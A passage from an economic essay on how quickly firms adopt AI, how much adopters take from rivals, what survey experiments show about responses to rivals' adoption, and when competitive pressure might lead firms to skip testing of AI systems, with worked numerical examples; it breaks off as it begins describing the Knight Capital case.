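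Firms can also learn from each other faster now. Until British engineers began to write manuals on running cotton mills in the 1830s, French owners learned mostly from nearby mills and from engineers they hired. Today one supplier may sell the same claims system to a dozen insurers and, when the first insurer finds a fault, fix it for all of them. This makes waiting more attractive, because late adopters avoid the early mistakes. It also lets them catch up faster.

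None of these technologies is a good precedent for how fast AI improves. The basic spinning machines stayed the same from 1806 until the 1840s, so mill owners had time to settle on a design that suited them. AI agents became able to finish much longer jobs within 2026. A firm that built its procedures around last year's model may have to rebuild them, which is another reason to wait.

But a better model may also need less reorganisation, because it can use a firm's existing software and handle more of the exceptions itself. The lag could become much shorter for many firms at once. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that new technologies sometimes bring little at first because they are not yet worth much to most users. If that explains AI's small gains so far, the firms now reporting no effect would begin to gain when the product became good enough, not at the end of a long adjustment, and a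 rival that had counted on a delay of several years would be wrong.

The lag may also be much shorter for new firms than for old ones. In North Carolina, almost all the cotton mills that opened after 1915 used electricity from the start, while many older mills kept their steam engines for years. By 1929, 77% of the power in the state's cotton mills was purchased electricity, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older. The American cotton industry was moving south at the time, partly for other reasons, and some of the northern mills' new competitors there had always run on electricity. Among factories that used AI before 2021, the older plants had the losses, and researchers found no measurable losses at the younger ones. An established insurer might therefore have several years before another old insurer gains much from AI, but much less time before a new company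 does.

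## From one firm's gain to its rivals' lost sales

A young insurer that gains from AI within a year doesn't harm an older one until some of the older one's customers leave. Premise 2 of the argument is that they will. For that to happen, the gain has to lower the cost of each policy, the young insurer has to use the savings to cut premiums or improve service, and customers have to care enough to switch. Some of the gain can be lost at each stage.

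### From productivity to price

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that a firm passes on to customers through lower prices. If a firm's unit cost falls by 2% and it then cuts its price by 1%, it has passed on half the saving. The price elasticity a single firm faces is the percentage by which its sales rise when it cuts its price by 1% and its rivals don't change theirs. If every home insurer cut premiums by 1%, hardly anyone would buy more insurance, but if only one did, it could win customers from the others.

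Suppose labour makes up 60% of a firm's costs, the firm passes on half of any saving, and it faces an elasticity of 4. Its labour productivity rises by 4%, the gain that *AI adoption, productivity and employment* estimated for European firms. A unit that used to cost 100 contained 60 of labour. It now contains 60 divided by 1.04, or 57.7, so unit cost falls by 2.3%. The firm cuts its price by half of that, and its sales rise by four times the price cut, or 4.6%. In general,

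rise in units sold = elasticity × pass-through × labour's share of cost × (1 − 1 / (1 + g))

where g is the rise in labour productivity.

| Rise in labour productivity | Fall in unit cost | Fall in price | Rise in units sold | Rise in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 4% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 13.8% | 6.9% | 28% | 19% |

Revenue rises less than unit sales because each unit is cheaper. The formula is accurate only for small price cuts. If the elasticity stayed at 4 throughout the price cut, the firm in the last row would sell about 33% more.

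The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected the 1.4% gain to take three years, so the extra sales would amount to less than 0.6% a year. Few rivals could distinguish that from ordinary ups and downs in sales. A 30% gain would alarm them, but so far AI has produced gains that large only on single tasks, not across whole firms.

All three cases assume that the firm's other costs per unit stay the same. That probably isn't true for the 4% gain, which came from capital deepening. If the extra equipment and software raise the other costs from 40 to 41.2 per unit, the saving falls from 2.3% to 1.1% and the sales increase falls from 4.6% to 2.2%. If wages also go up by 1%, the saving is about 0.5% and sales rise by about 1%.

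Half is a reasonable guess for how much of a cost saving a large firm passes on in lower prices. Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2018), in *International Shocks, Variable Markups and Domestic Prices*, estimated how Belgian manufacturers set their prices. When a typical firm's own costs fell by 10%, it cut its price by about 6%. Small firms passed on the whole change and large firms about half. The European gains from AI went mostly to medium and large firms, which tend to keep more of a saving than small firms do.

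A firm can also win customers by improving quality, even if its costs don't fall. If households value a claim paid in one day instead of seven as much as 1% off the premium, an insurer facing an elasticity of 4 gains about 4% more customers by paying faster. Some firms may be taking this route. In a 2025 survey of about 6,000 firms, analysed by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, about 70% used AI, but only 7% called their use significant. According to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), those intensive users expected to raise their selling prices by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did. They may be offering something better or have enough market power to charge more, but either way they are not undercutting their rivals.

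### What each rival loses

The adopter's new customers come from several rivals. In a market of ten equal firms where total sales stay the same, a single adopter that gains 4.6% takes about 0.5% of sales from each of the other nine. Even after a 30% rise in productivity, it takes only about 3% from each.

A firm that holds out alone is much worse off. If the other nine have all gained 4% and cut their prices accordingly, the tenth is about 1.2% more expensive and loses about 4.5% of its sales. If the nine have gained 30%, it loses roughly a quarter. The first adopter therefore puts little pressure on its rivals, and most of the pressure comes as adoption spreads.

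The tenth firm could also cut its price, even though its costs haven't fallen. Amiti and colleagues found that a typical manufacturer lowers its price by about 4% when its competitors lower theirs by 10%. If the tenth firm did the same in the 4% case, it would lose about 2.8% of its sales instead of 4.5%, but it would earn about 0.5% less on everything it still sold. If it keeps $12 of every $100 in revenue as profit, the price cut alone would reduce its profit by about 4%. Sales figures can therefore understate the pressure on a firm that defends its market share.

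These are losses after customers have had time to switch. If household policies renew evenly through the year, only a quarter of customers can leave in the first three months, and a firm heading for a 4.5% loss will have lost about 1.1% by then.

### Regulated prices, loyal customers and commodities

The elasticity of 4 is an assumption, and so are the figures in the next table. The table shows how much the result depends on the market.

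| Market | Share of saving passed on | Elasticity | Rise in units sold after a 4% gain | After a 30% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Half | 4 | 4.6% | 28% |
| Regulated price, before the next review | None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Loyal customers | A quarter | 1.5 | 0.9% | 5% |
| Commodity | Half | 20 | 23% | As much as the firm can produce |

Where a regulator fixes the price, a firm that adopts AI keeps its whole saving and its rivals lose nothing until the next price review. If the regulator then lowers the price for everyone, based on the costs of the more efficient firms, a firm that hasn't adopted AI earns less on every sale.

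Firms with loyal customers can go longer without adopting AI. People seldom change accountants over a small difference in fees, so a firm that adopts AI has little reason to cut its fees slightly. Even a 30% productivity gain raises its sales by only about 5%, and its rivals have years to respond.

In commodity markets such as steel and wheat, buyers choose the cheapest product. But a small producer that cuts its costs with AI has no reason to charge less, because it can already sell everything it makes at the market price. It keeps the saving and expands. The price falls only after many producers have done the same, and a producer without AI then sells as much as before at a lower price. If the price drops by 2.3% and that producer used to earn a profit of 5 on every 100 of revenue, it loses nearly half of its profit.

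### Why a firm may prefer to wait

A firm can do better by adopting AI later, when the technology has improved, even if it expects to lose some sales in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. A firm that has already deployed AI gains only part of any later improvement, because it has built its procedures around the old version.

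Suppose an AI system is worth 10 a year to an insurer today and costs 12 to install. An installed system picks up a quarter of next year's improvement. A pilot costs 2 and teaches the staff enough to get 20% more out of whatever the insurer installs later. Ignoring interest, the insurer's total over two years is:

| Value of next year's technology | Deploy now | Pilot now, deploy next year | Wait, deploy next year |
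|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 | 10 | 8 |
| 40 | 15.5 | 34 | 28 |

Deploying now is the best choice if the technology doubles in value, but the worst if it quadruples. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but also strengthens the case for waiting, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox.

The paradox depends heavily on the early adopter being stuck with its first system. If the insurer could pay another 12 next year to replace it, deploying now would bring in 26 in the second row, almost as much as waiting. If running a live system also taught its staff as much as a pilot would, the total would be 34, the same as for the pilot. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, leaves competition out of the model. In the second row, deploying now would become the better choice only if a rival took more than 12.5 from the waiting insurer within the year.

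Waiting also lets a firm learn from others' mistakes, as the later French mill owners did. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, surveys models in which each firm therefore prefers that another go first, and a useful technology can go unused. Adoption can be slow. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for about 80% of the country's steel capacity.

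Some evidence suggests that late adopters do better. Hoppe describes studies of 50 product markets by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, in which almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants were more successful on average. But those firms were launching new products, which is riskier than automating an insurer's claims office. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) compares companies that hired AI specialists in 2016 or 2017 with companies that started later. AI did more for the later adopters' productivity when their field was readier for it. The early adopters gained no measurable benefit from such readiness, which fits the idea that they committed too soon. The study predates AI agents, and hiring specialists to build AI systems is a bigger commitment than buying a subscription.

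### When moving first pays

The best-known models of the opposite case are by Jennifer Reinganum (1981) and by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985). Two identical firms can adopt a technology that lowers their costs, and adopting gets cheaper every year. In Hoppe's account, the models need two conditions on annual profits:

Π_L > Π_2 > Π_0 > Π_F and Π_L − Π_0 > Π_2 − Π_F

- Π_L is the profit of a firm that has adopted alone.
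- Π_2 is each firm's profit when both have adopted.
- Π_0 is each firm's profit when neither has.
- Π_F is the profit of a firm whose rival alone has adopted.

The first condition means that an adopter takes business from its rival. The second means that the first firm to adopt gains more profit from adopting than the second firm does.

In an example with two firms, a firm earns 16 a year if it alone has adopted, 10.5 if both have, 10 if neither has, and 8.5 if only its rival has. Adopting costs 60 at the start, the cost falls continuously at 30% a year, and the interest rate is 10%. Waiting therefore saves 40% of the current cost per year. The first firm to adopt gives up 6 a year by waiting, so it should adopt once the cost has fallen to 15, after about 4.6 years. The second gives up 2 a year, so it should adopt once the cost has fallen to 5, after about 8.3 years.

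In Reinganum's version, each firm commits in advance to an adoption date. The present value of the first firm's profits is 104, and the second's is 97. Fudenberg and Tirole drop the commitment. Both firms now want to be first, so each plans to adopt slightly before the other, and the first adoption date gets earlier until being first is no better than being second. In the example, that date is about one year and four months in, when adopting still costs 40. Each firm ends up with 93, compared with 100 if neither had ever adopted.

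A race starts if going first is worth more than going second at the date that suits the first firm best:

advantage of going first = (Π_L − Π_F) × D − (C₁ − C₂)

Here D is the length of the lead in years, discounted to today, and C₁ and C₂ are the discounted costs of adopting first and second. In the example D is 1.93, C₁ is 9.45 and C₂ is 2.18, so the advantage is 14.5 minus 7.3, or about 7.2. The firms race when the advantage is positive, and each waits for the other when it is negative.

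Cheap copying can reverse the result. If the second firm could copy the first for a quarter of the usual cost, it would follow at once whenever the first firm had waited more than 3.7 years, leaving the first firm no lead. Neither firm would then adopt for almost 13 years, until the cost had fallen to 1.25. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) also finds, in a model with uncertain demand, that the cost of imitation determines whether firms race or wait for each other. Its example is the drug industry, where competitors can easily copy most medicines but not vaccines. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) gives the second firm a cost advantage and finds that it enters straight after the first only when demand is very high. In Hoppe's own model the technology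 may fail, and if failure is likely enough, both firms wait to see what happens to the other.

An insurer that buys its claims system from an outside supplier has a lead only until the supplier sells the same system to a competitor, and any early dip in productivity uses up part of that lead. A system trained on the insurer's own claims records is harder to copy, which gives the insurer a stronger reason to adopt before its rivals. With cheap subscriptions, the lead is short but adopting early costs little, so firms may adopt quickly even though being a few months late would do them little harm.

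There is little direct evidence on which kind of game firms play. Hoppe reports that American newspapers in the 1960s were less likely to buy offset printing presses in towns where their only competitor had closed, so rivalry seems to have sped up adoption in that industry. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that the order in which firms adopted them mattered.

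### Walmart and its rivals

American retail offers a clear test of premise 2, because one firm had a large and lasting lead. According to McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001), Walmart's labour productivity in 1987 was 44% above that of other general merchandise stores. (The study's summary gives 40%.)

| Year | Walmart's productivity lead | Walmart's share of sales |
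|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 44% | 9% |
| 1995 | 48% | 27% |
| 1999 | 41% | 30% |

Walmart competed mainly on price and passed part of its cost advantage on to shoppers. Higher sales lowered its logistics costs and gave it more power over suppliers, and it used the savings to cut prices again. With labour at 60% of cost, the calculation would turn a 44% lead in labour productivity into about 37% more sales, but Walmart's market share tripled in eight years. The formula leaves out new stores and the feedback between lower prices and lower costs. Better buying and larger stores also helped, so Walmart's growth was not due to labour productivity alone.

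The other retailers' combined share fell from 91% to 73%. They lost about 2.7% of their share per year to a competitor with a productivity lead of more than 40%. If such losses shrank in proportion to the lead, a rival with a 4% lead would take about a quarter of 1% of their share per year. This scaling is crude, but it suggests that the average gain from AI so far would take a long time to hurt competitors.

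Rivals took a long time to respond even to Walmart. It had used computers to track stock since 1969 and barcode scanning since 1980, and other chains could buy the same equipment. McKinsey Global Institute dates the broad response to around 1995, eight years after the first figures in the table. Sears cut more than 10% of its general merchandise staff, and Target's vice-chairman called Target the "world's premier student of Wal-Mart". Smaller chains such as Meijer changed the most because they had to in order to survive. Between 1995 and 1999, competitors raised their productivity by 28% and Walmart raised its own by another 20%. Some of these gains came from shoppers choosing more expensive goods, which had little to do with copying. Walmart's market share grew by only three percentage points in those four years, after growing by 18 points in the previous eight.

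Many other stores never caught up. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, followed individual stores through the 1990s and found that almost all of the growth in retail labour productivity came from more productive stores opening and much less productive ones closing. French cotton spinning also improved largely because weak producers closed.

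That finding seems to conflict with McKinsey Global Institute's account of rivals that improved. Part of the reason is that Foster and colleagues follow stores, while McKinsey follows companies. A chain that closes ten small shops and opens two large ones becomes more productive as a company, although no individual store has improved. Foster and colleagues also cover all of retail, where many small shops did not belong to a chain. *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2024) describes how large national firms came to dominate a sector of small ones, with expansion in the 1980s and 1990s and consolidation in the 2000s.

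So premise 2 held in American retail, but it took years and the leading firm was exceptional. McKinsey Global Institute calls a productivity gap of more than 40% extremely unusual. Other chains that came to dominate their part of retail typically had a lead about half that size.

### AI adopters and market share

If AI adopters are taking customers from their competitors, their revenue should grow faster than that of similar firms. The adopters that Rice and Guerrini studied have had no clear lead in revenue growth, even since ChatGPT's release. Over the whole period, medium-sized and large adopters grew more slowly than their matched companies, and small adopters grew about as fast.

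Other studies are more favourable to premise 2. Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems* summarises a speech by Philip Lane of the European Central Bank's executive board, who said that euro area firms using AI intensively had stronger revenue growth and wider operating margins. The advantage is smaller when financial firms are excluded, and well-capitalised firms are more likely to adopt AI in the first place. Intensive users in Ferrando and colleagues' survey also expect faster turnover growth, but this is a forecast by managers who have already invested in AI.

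Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) estimate in *AI, Productivity, Innovation* that AI raised total factor productivity (TFP) by 8.87% at adopters, while TFP at non-adopters fell by 0.7%. Lost customers could explain that fall, since TFP drops when a firm loses customers but keeps its staff and buildings. But adopters also employed more inventors, and some of them may have come from non-adopters, which would lower TFP there even if no customers left. They found no significant change in adopters' operating costs, so cheaper production is unlikely to explain much of adopters' gain.

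The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, points out that some data cover companies that invent AI, some cover companies that use it, and some measure what investors believe about a company instead of what it does. A company that sells AI products can grow quickly while the companies that buy them do not. None of these studies tracks customers moving from one firm to another.

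Adopters may also be keeping their savings. Since ChatGPT's release, the adopters in Rice and Guerrini's data have had operating margins before depreciation about 2.2 percentage points higher than those of their matches, a marginally significant difference. The two groups' margins had already begun to diverge before adoption, so AI may not be the cause. If AI is the cause, competitors have lost few customers so far, but their rivals have more money to cut prices later.

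## How firms react when rivals adopt

Firms that adopt AI have taken few customers from their competitors so far. Premise 3, that competitors respond by deploying AI themselves, therefore depends for now mostly on what managers do when they hear that a rival is adopting it.

If ten insurers in one country buy AI in the same year, they may be reacting to each other or to the same new model, so the timing of purchases alone can't show whether firms respond to their rivals. To separate the two explanations, researchers give accurate information about rivals to a random half of a group of firms and compare their plans with those of the other half. This tests for strategic complementarity, in which one firm's adoption makes adoption more attractive to its rivals.

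Menkhoff (2025, *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*) ran such an experiment in Germany. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025, *The Innovation Race*) ran one through a Bank of Italy survey, and Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (*Innovation without borders*) ran one through a European Central Bank survey.

| | Menkhoff | Cullen and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Mid-2024 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
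| Firms | German | About 3,080 Italian firms, most with at least 20 employees | 3,316 firms in twelve euro area countries, more than half with fewer than 15 employees |
| Information | Studies of AI's productivity gains, or AI adoption in the firm's industry | Share of similar firms using AI or robots | Share of similar firms that had invested in AI, at home and in Germany, France and Italy |
| Main outcome | Adoption a year later, and prices | Whether the firm intends to use AI or robots by 2027 | Share of the next year's investment that the firm plans to spend on AI |

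### Correcting executives' guesses

In the European experiment, a senior executive at each firm first guessed what share of firms in the same country, sector and size class had invested in AI by June 2025. The average guess was about 16%, 14 percentage points too low. Interviewers then gave half of the executives the actual share, along with the figure for Germany, France and Italy. These figures came from an earlier round of the survey, and some were based on very few replies. Executives at larger Finnish construction firms, for example, heard that 75% of their peers had invested, a figure that came from eight replies.

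Every executive then forecast what share of similar domestic firms would invest in AI over the next year. Those who had heard the figures expected 27.9%, compared with 23.6% in the control group, which had heard nothing. They also planned to spend 10.1% of their own firm's investment on AI, compared with 8.3% in the control group.

Baumann and colleagues used the random information as an instrument for executives' beliefs. They estimated that each extra point of expected investment by domestic peers raised a firm's own planned AI share by 0.57 points. The estimate for foreign peers was −0.22, which could be due to chance. Expectations rose by 4.3 points for domestic peers and 3.3 points for foreign ones, so the two estimates together imply that plans rose by about 1.7 points (0.57 × 4.3 − 0.22 × 3.3), close to the actual 1.8. If the foreign effect is really zero, the domestic one must be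 nearer 0.42 (1.8 / 4.3), which would still be a strong response.

Almost all of the effect came from the 70% of firms that already used AI. Among them, for every 10 points by which an executive had underestimated domestic peers, learning the actual figure raised the planned AI share by about 1.8 points. Among non-users the increase was 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Non-users also barely changed their forecast of domestic rivals after seeing the domestic figure, so the experiment cannot show what they would do if they believed it. This leaves a gap in the evidence for premise 3, because non-users are the firms that competition is supposed to force to adopt.

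### Why the Italian firms responded on robots and not on AI

Cullen and colleagues found that Italian firms underestimated their competitors' use of AI and robots by almost 25 points. Hearing the true figure raised the share of firms that intended to use robots by 2027 from 37.6% to 44.3%. The share intending to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and the share intending to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

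For robots, each extra percentage point of expected adoption by competitors raised a firm's own probability of adopting by 0.704 points. Adoption therefore spreads from firm to firm, but the effect shrinks at each step. If a subsidy leads an extra 1% of firms to buy robots and their rivals expect this, about another 0.7% follow, then 0.5%, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.704), or about 3.4%. The same calculation doesn't work for the European figure of 0.57, because it relates the share of firms that invest to the share of one firm's budget.

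The two results on AI conflict less than they seem to. The Italian survey measured whether a firm would use AI at all, and about half of the control group already intended to, which left fewer firms to persuade than for robots. The European survey measured how much firms would spend, and a firm that already uses AI can still plan to spend more. Baumann and colleagues also tested whether firms planned any AI investment at all, but the estimate of 0.54, with a standard error of 0.39, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Neither experiment detected an effect on whether firms planned to use or invest in AI at all.

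The Italian firms also heard a single figure for AI and robots combined, which a factory owner could reasonably have read as mostly about robots. Cullen and colleagues add that Italian firms mostly experimented with AI, while those with robots tended to use them extensively, so a competitor's robots may have seemed a more urgent threat than its AI trial.

Timing may matter too. The Italian survey ran from February to May 2025. The European interviews took place between 19 November and 15 December, according to the trial's registration, *Innovation Across Borders*. The share of Italian firms using AI had risen by 14 percentage points in the year before the Italian survey, so executives may have taken news about AI more seriously by December, though neither experiment can test this.

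Finally, the Italian experiment was not precise enough to reliably detect a moderate effect. Cullen and colleagues could not rule out increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI. These margins imply a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the true effect for AI had been 6.7 points, the same as for robots, the experiment would have found a significant result only a little more than half the time.

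Italian firms are probably not unusual in how they respond. In the European experiment, the estimated response was larger in Germany, France and Italy taken together than in the other nine countries.

### Fear of losing business, or learning that the tool works

News that rivals are adopting can change a manager's mind for two reasons. The manager may fear losing business to them, or may conclude that the technology works, since others are paying for it. Baumann and colleagues call these the competition channel and the learning channel. With a single country, their model reduces to

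k = (1 − λ) × r + λ × K

- k is how much the firm adopts.
- r is the return it expects from the technology.
- K is how much it expects its rivals to adopt.
- λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the complementarity.

Suppose r and K are both 8 and λ is 0.5, so the firm adopts 8. If the news raises K to 12 and leaves r unchanged, the firm adopts 10. A firm that ignores its rivals, so that λ is 0, also moves from 8 to 10 if the same news convinces its managers that the return is 10. Researchers who measure only plans cannot tell these firms apart. But the first firm has a reason to hurry because its rivals are moving, while the second has less to lose by installing the tool slowly.

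Executives' different responses to news about domestic and foreign peers are some evidence that competition drives the response. AI software works much the same in Austria as in Germany, so if Austrian executives were only learning whether it works, news about German firms should have persuaded them too. However, Baumann and colleagues point out that firms may learn more from peers that share their culture and institutions.

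Competition should push firms to adopt AI more strongly in crowded markets, since a monopolist has no rivals to fear. Baumann and colleagues report suggestive evidence of this, with a response of 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones. But the information raised planned AI spending by 1.4 points for every 10 points of underestimation in both kinds of market. The method in effect divides the change in plans by the change in forecasts, and the 0.80 is higher because executives in less concentrated markets changed their forecasts of domestic rivals less. Dividing by a small and uncertain number gives an unreliable result, and the researchers warn that this estimate may suffer from a weak instrument.

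In Italy, firms' response on robots was, if anything, larger in concentrated markets and at firms with high markups, though these differences could be due to chance. Cullen and colleagues conclude that competition is unlikely to be the only explanation for the response.

Menkhoff's experiment comes closest to separating the two channels, because it gave some firms information about the technology and others information about their industry. The trial's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), describes a plan to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups. One would read about studies that found substantial productivity gains from generative AI, another would read how widely firms in its industry had adopted AI, and the third would read nothing.

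Both kinds of information raised managers' estimates of what AI could do for productivity, so managers do learn something about the tool from news about rivals. In response, firms that already used AI cut their prices, possibly because they expected more competitors to have lower costs. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business. Fear of losing customers doesn't easily explain that optimism, but perhaps they expected to adopt AI and benefit from it.

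### What firms give as their reasons

The European survey also asked firms that used AI for their two main reasons for doing so. Improving core processes came first (28%), followed by improving other processes (25%), supporting research and innovation (14%), reducing personnel costs (12%) and expanding the range of products (9%). Better processes were the leading motive across countries, sectors and firm sizes (Ferrando et al.). None of these reasons is about competitors. A firm that improved its processes because a rival had done so would choose the same answer as one that had never thought about rivals, so the survey cannot show how many firms felt pressure from competitors.

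British figures are similar. According to Nasstar's *The AI skills gap uncovered*, 65% of current and prospective adopters wanted AI to increase efficiency or productivity. In a Microsoft-commissioned survey that asked more directly about competition, 84% of British organisations were using AI for competitive advantage, up from 40% in 2025, and almost a quarter of leaders worried that competitors were adopting faster (ITPro, *Microsoft says fear of falling behind is driving an AI arms race*). Microsoft sells AI and benefits if executives believe they are in a race, but about three quarters of the leaders did not report that worry.

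Executives also have to satisfy investors, who may expect AI announcements. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, ranked listed American companies against their peers by how much they discussed their AI investment in annual reports or earnings calls, and by the share of their staff with AI skills. Both rankings are in tenths, so a company in the seventh tenth for talk and the fourth for staff has a gap of three. Ju measured pressure from rivals by comparing their research spending with the company's.

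Companies under more pressure invested more in AI, but their talk about it increased more than their investment. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure widened the gap by about 0.8 tenths. The effect was stronger at companies whose shares traded easily and whose cost of raising equity was low, which Ju attributes to the larger rewards they get from enthusiastic investors. So some of the response to rivals consists of announcements, which a company can make without deploying anything. Boards may press executives in a similar way, but their discussions are private, and there is much less evidence about them.

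### From plans to adoption

The European and Italian results are all stated plans, which executives can report without following through. About three quarters of the firms in the European control group planned to make some investment in AI over the next year, yet on average they expected only 24% of similar firms to invest. Those similar firms were answering the same question, so executives must be overstating their own plans, underestimating their peers, or both. Since only about 28% of firms had ever invested in AI by June 2025, some of these plans are probably optimistic. The Italian survey shows the same pattern. About half of the firms in the control group intended to use each kind of AI by 2027, but they expected only 19% of their competitors to be using AI or robots by then.

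Some executives may also have raised their plans because they thought the researchers wanted them to. This is less likely to be the main explanation because the Italian firms raised their plans for robots but not for AI, and the European firms heard both the domestic and foreign figures but responded only to the domestic one.

Menkhoff has the best evidence that information changes what firms do. Firms were more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the person answering the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. Respondents with little authority may have been just as persuaded but unable to act. Cullen and colleagues hope to follow the Italian firms in later surveys and in tax and customs records, which could show whether those that planned to buy robots did so.

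These experiments suggest that expected gains can lead firms to adopt AI before anyone has realised them. The interviewers in the European experiment told executives only that similar firms had invested, not whether those firms had gained from it. Planned spending on AI still rose by about a fifth. Some of Menkhoff's firms adopted AI after reading about other organisations' gains. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with German tax advisers, learning how much of their work software could automate made firms more willing to adopt AI, even without news about rivals. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were also using AI without having seen a gain from it.

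However, none of the three main experiments measured deployment. A manager can act on a forecast by starting a cheap trial, and the extra 1.8% of investment that the European firms planned could pay for either testing or live use.

Beliefs about rivals can also slow adoption. A minority of European executives had overestimated their rivals' use of AI, and they lowered their own planned AI spending when interviewers corrected them.

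## When pressure to adopt becomes pressure to skip tests

A manager who hears that rivals are investing in AI can respond with a trial that exposes no customers to mistakes. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that a firm can respond in time only by cutting its tests. Whether a firm would cut them depends on how much loss the tests prevent and how much profit the firm gives up while waiting for the results.

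### A rule for testing

Testing pays if the expected loss it prevents is larger than the profit lost by waiting:

(p₀ − p₁) × L × b > S × t + K

- p₀ is the chance of a bad failure if the firm deploys without the test, and p₁ is the chance after the test.
- L is the total cost of the failure.
- b is the share of that cost that the firm itself bears.
- S is what the system saves the firm in a year.
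- t is the length of the test in years.
- K is the profit lost on customers who leave because of the delay.

Suppose a company that runs payroll for small businesses wants AI to prepare the payslips. It has annual revenue of €100 million and costs of €90 million, 60% of which are labour. In a bad failure, it would pay thousands of people the wrong amount, at a cost of €10 million. A three-month test cuts the chance of such a failure from 10% to 3%, which reduces the expected loss by €0.7 million. Assume for now that the company bears the whole cost of a failure and loses no clients while it tests.

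If the system raises labour productivity by 4%, costs fall by 2.3%, or €2.1 million a year. Waiting three months to test it then costs €0.52 million, so the test is worth running. With a 30% gain, costs fall by €12.5 million a year and waiting costs €3.1 million, so the company does better to deploy without testing. Testing stops being worthwhile at a gain of about 5.5%. A dip in productivity after the launch would change this very little, because the test postpones the dip as well as the gain.

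Most estimates of AI's effect on whole firms are below 5%. Executives in the central banks' survey expected a gain of 1.4% over three years, and with a gain that size, waiting would cost €0.19 million, about a quarter of the losses the test prevents. But managers act on the gain they expect, so a board that believes a supplier's promise of 30% will skip the test even if the gain turns out to be 4%.

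So far, this calculation leaves out rivals. A payroll company without competitors would lose the same €3.1 million by waiting and would also skip the test, so this is not yet rushed deployment.

### What rivals add

Rivals affect the rule through K. Suppose the other payroll companies already use AI to answer clients' questions the same day, and clients value this as much as a 1% discount. With a price elasticity of 4, a company without AI would lose about 4% of its clients over a year. If contracts renew evenly through the year, a quarter come up for renewal during the test, and the company loses 1% of its clients and €1 million in yearly revenue.

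If the company earns 10 cents on each euro of revenue, it loses €0.1 million of profit. With a 4% productivity gain, waiting now costs €0.62 million, and the test is still barely worth its cost. But a company can't dismiss staff the day a client leaves, so at first it may lose 30 cents of profit on each euro of lost revenue. Waiting then costs €0.82 million, and the company deploys without the test.

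| Situation | Productivity gain above which the company skips the test |
|---|---|
| Company bears the whole failure and loses no clients by waiting | 5.5% |
| Clients leave, at 10 cents of lost profit per euro of revenue | 4.7% |
| Clients leave, at 30 cents per euro | 3.1% |
| Company bears half of the failure and loses no clients | 2.7% |
| Managers think failure is a fifth as likely as it is, and no clients leave | 1.0% |

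In the 30-cent case, competition therefore makes a company skip the test only if its gain is between 3.1% and 5.5%, which is roughly where the higher estimates for whole firms lie. A company with a smaller gain tests regardless of what its rivals do, and one with a larger gain would skip the test even without rivals.

Price cuts by rivals add less pressure than faster service does. Suppose the other companies have gained 4% and passed on half the saving, as in the earlier pricing example. The payroll company would lose about 1.1% of its clients during the test, worth €1.1 million of revenue. To keep them, it would have to deploy and cut its own fees by about 1.2%, which would cost it €0.29 million on the contracts renewing in those months. If it earns 25 cents on each euro of revenue it keeps, the profit lost with those clients would be nearly the same as the cost of the fee cut. Its rivals'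 lower prices would therefore hurt it about as much whether it waited or deployed.

The factors in the last two rows of the table also have nothing to do with competition, but they lower the threshold more than competition does. A company that bears only half of the €10 million saves just €0.35 million by testing, less than the €0.52 million it loses by waiting at a 4% gain. Overconfidence also lowers the threshold. If managers think the chance of failure is 2% and that the test would cut it to 0.6%, they value the test at only €0.14 million.

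A firm under pressure may also shorten its test instead of dropping it. At a 10% gain, three months of testing cost €1.2 million and prevent €0.7 million in losses. But if the first month alone cut the chance of failure to 5%, that month would cost €0.41 million and prevent €0.5 million in losses. The shorter test would miss faults that take longer to appear, such as errors in year-end tax forms.

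Making mistakes reversible can protect people better than testing does. Suppose the company holds each payment for two days so that it can correct errors, and a failure then costs €2 million. The expected loss without the test is €0.2 million, compared with €0.3 million if the company runs the test but doesn't hold payments. In that case, the company could reasonably skip the three-month test, and its clients would be safer than with the test alone.

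### Launches tied to the calendar

A well-documented failure of a hurried launch involves ordinary software. Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. In July 2012 regulators approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, describes what happened next.

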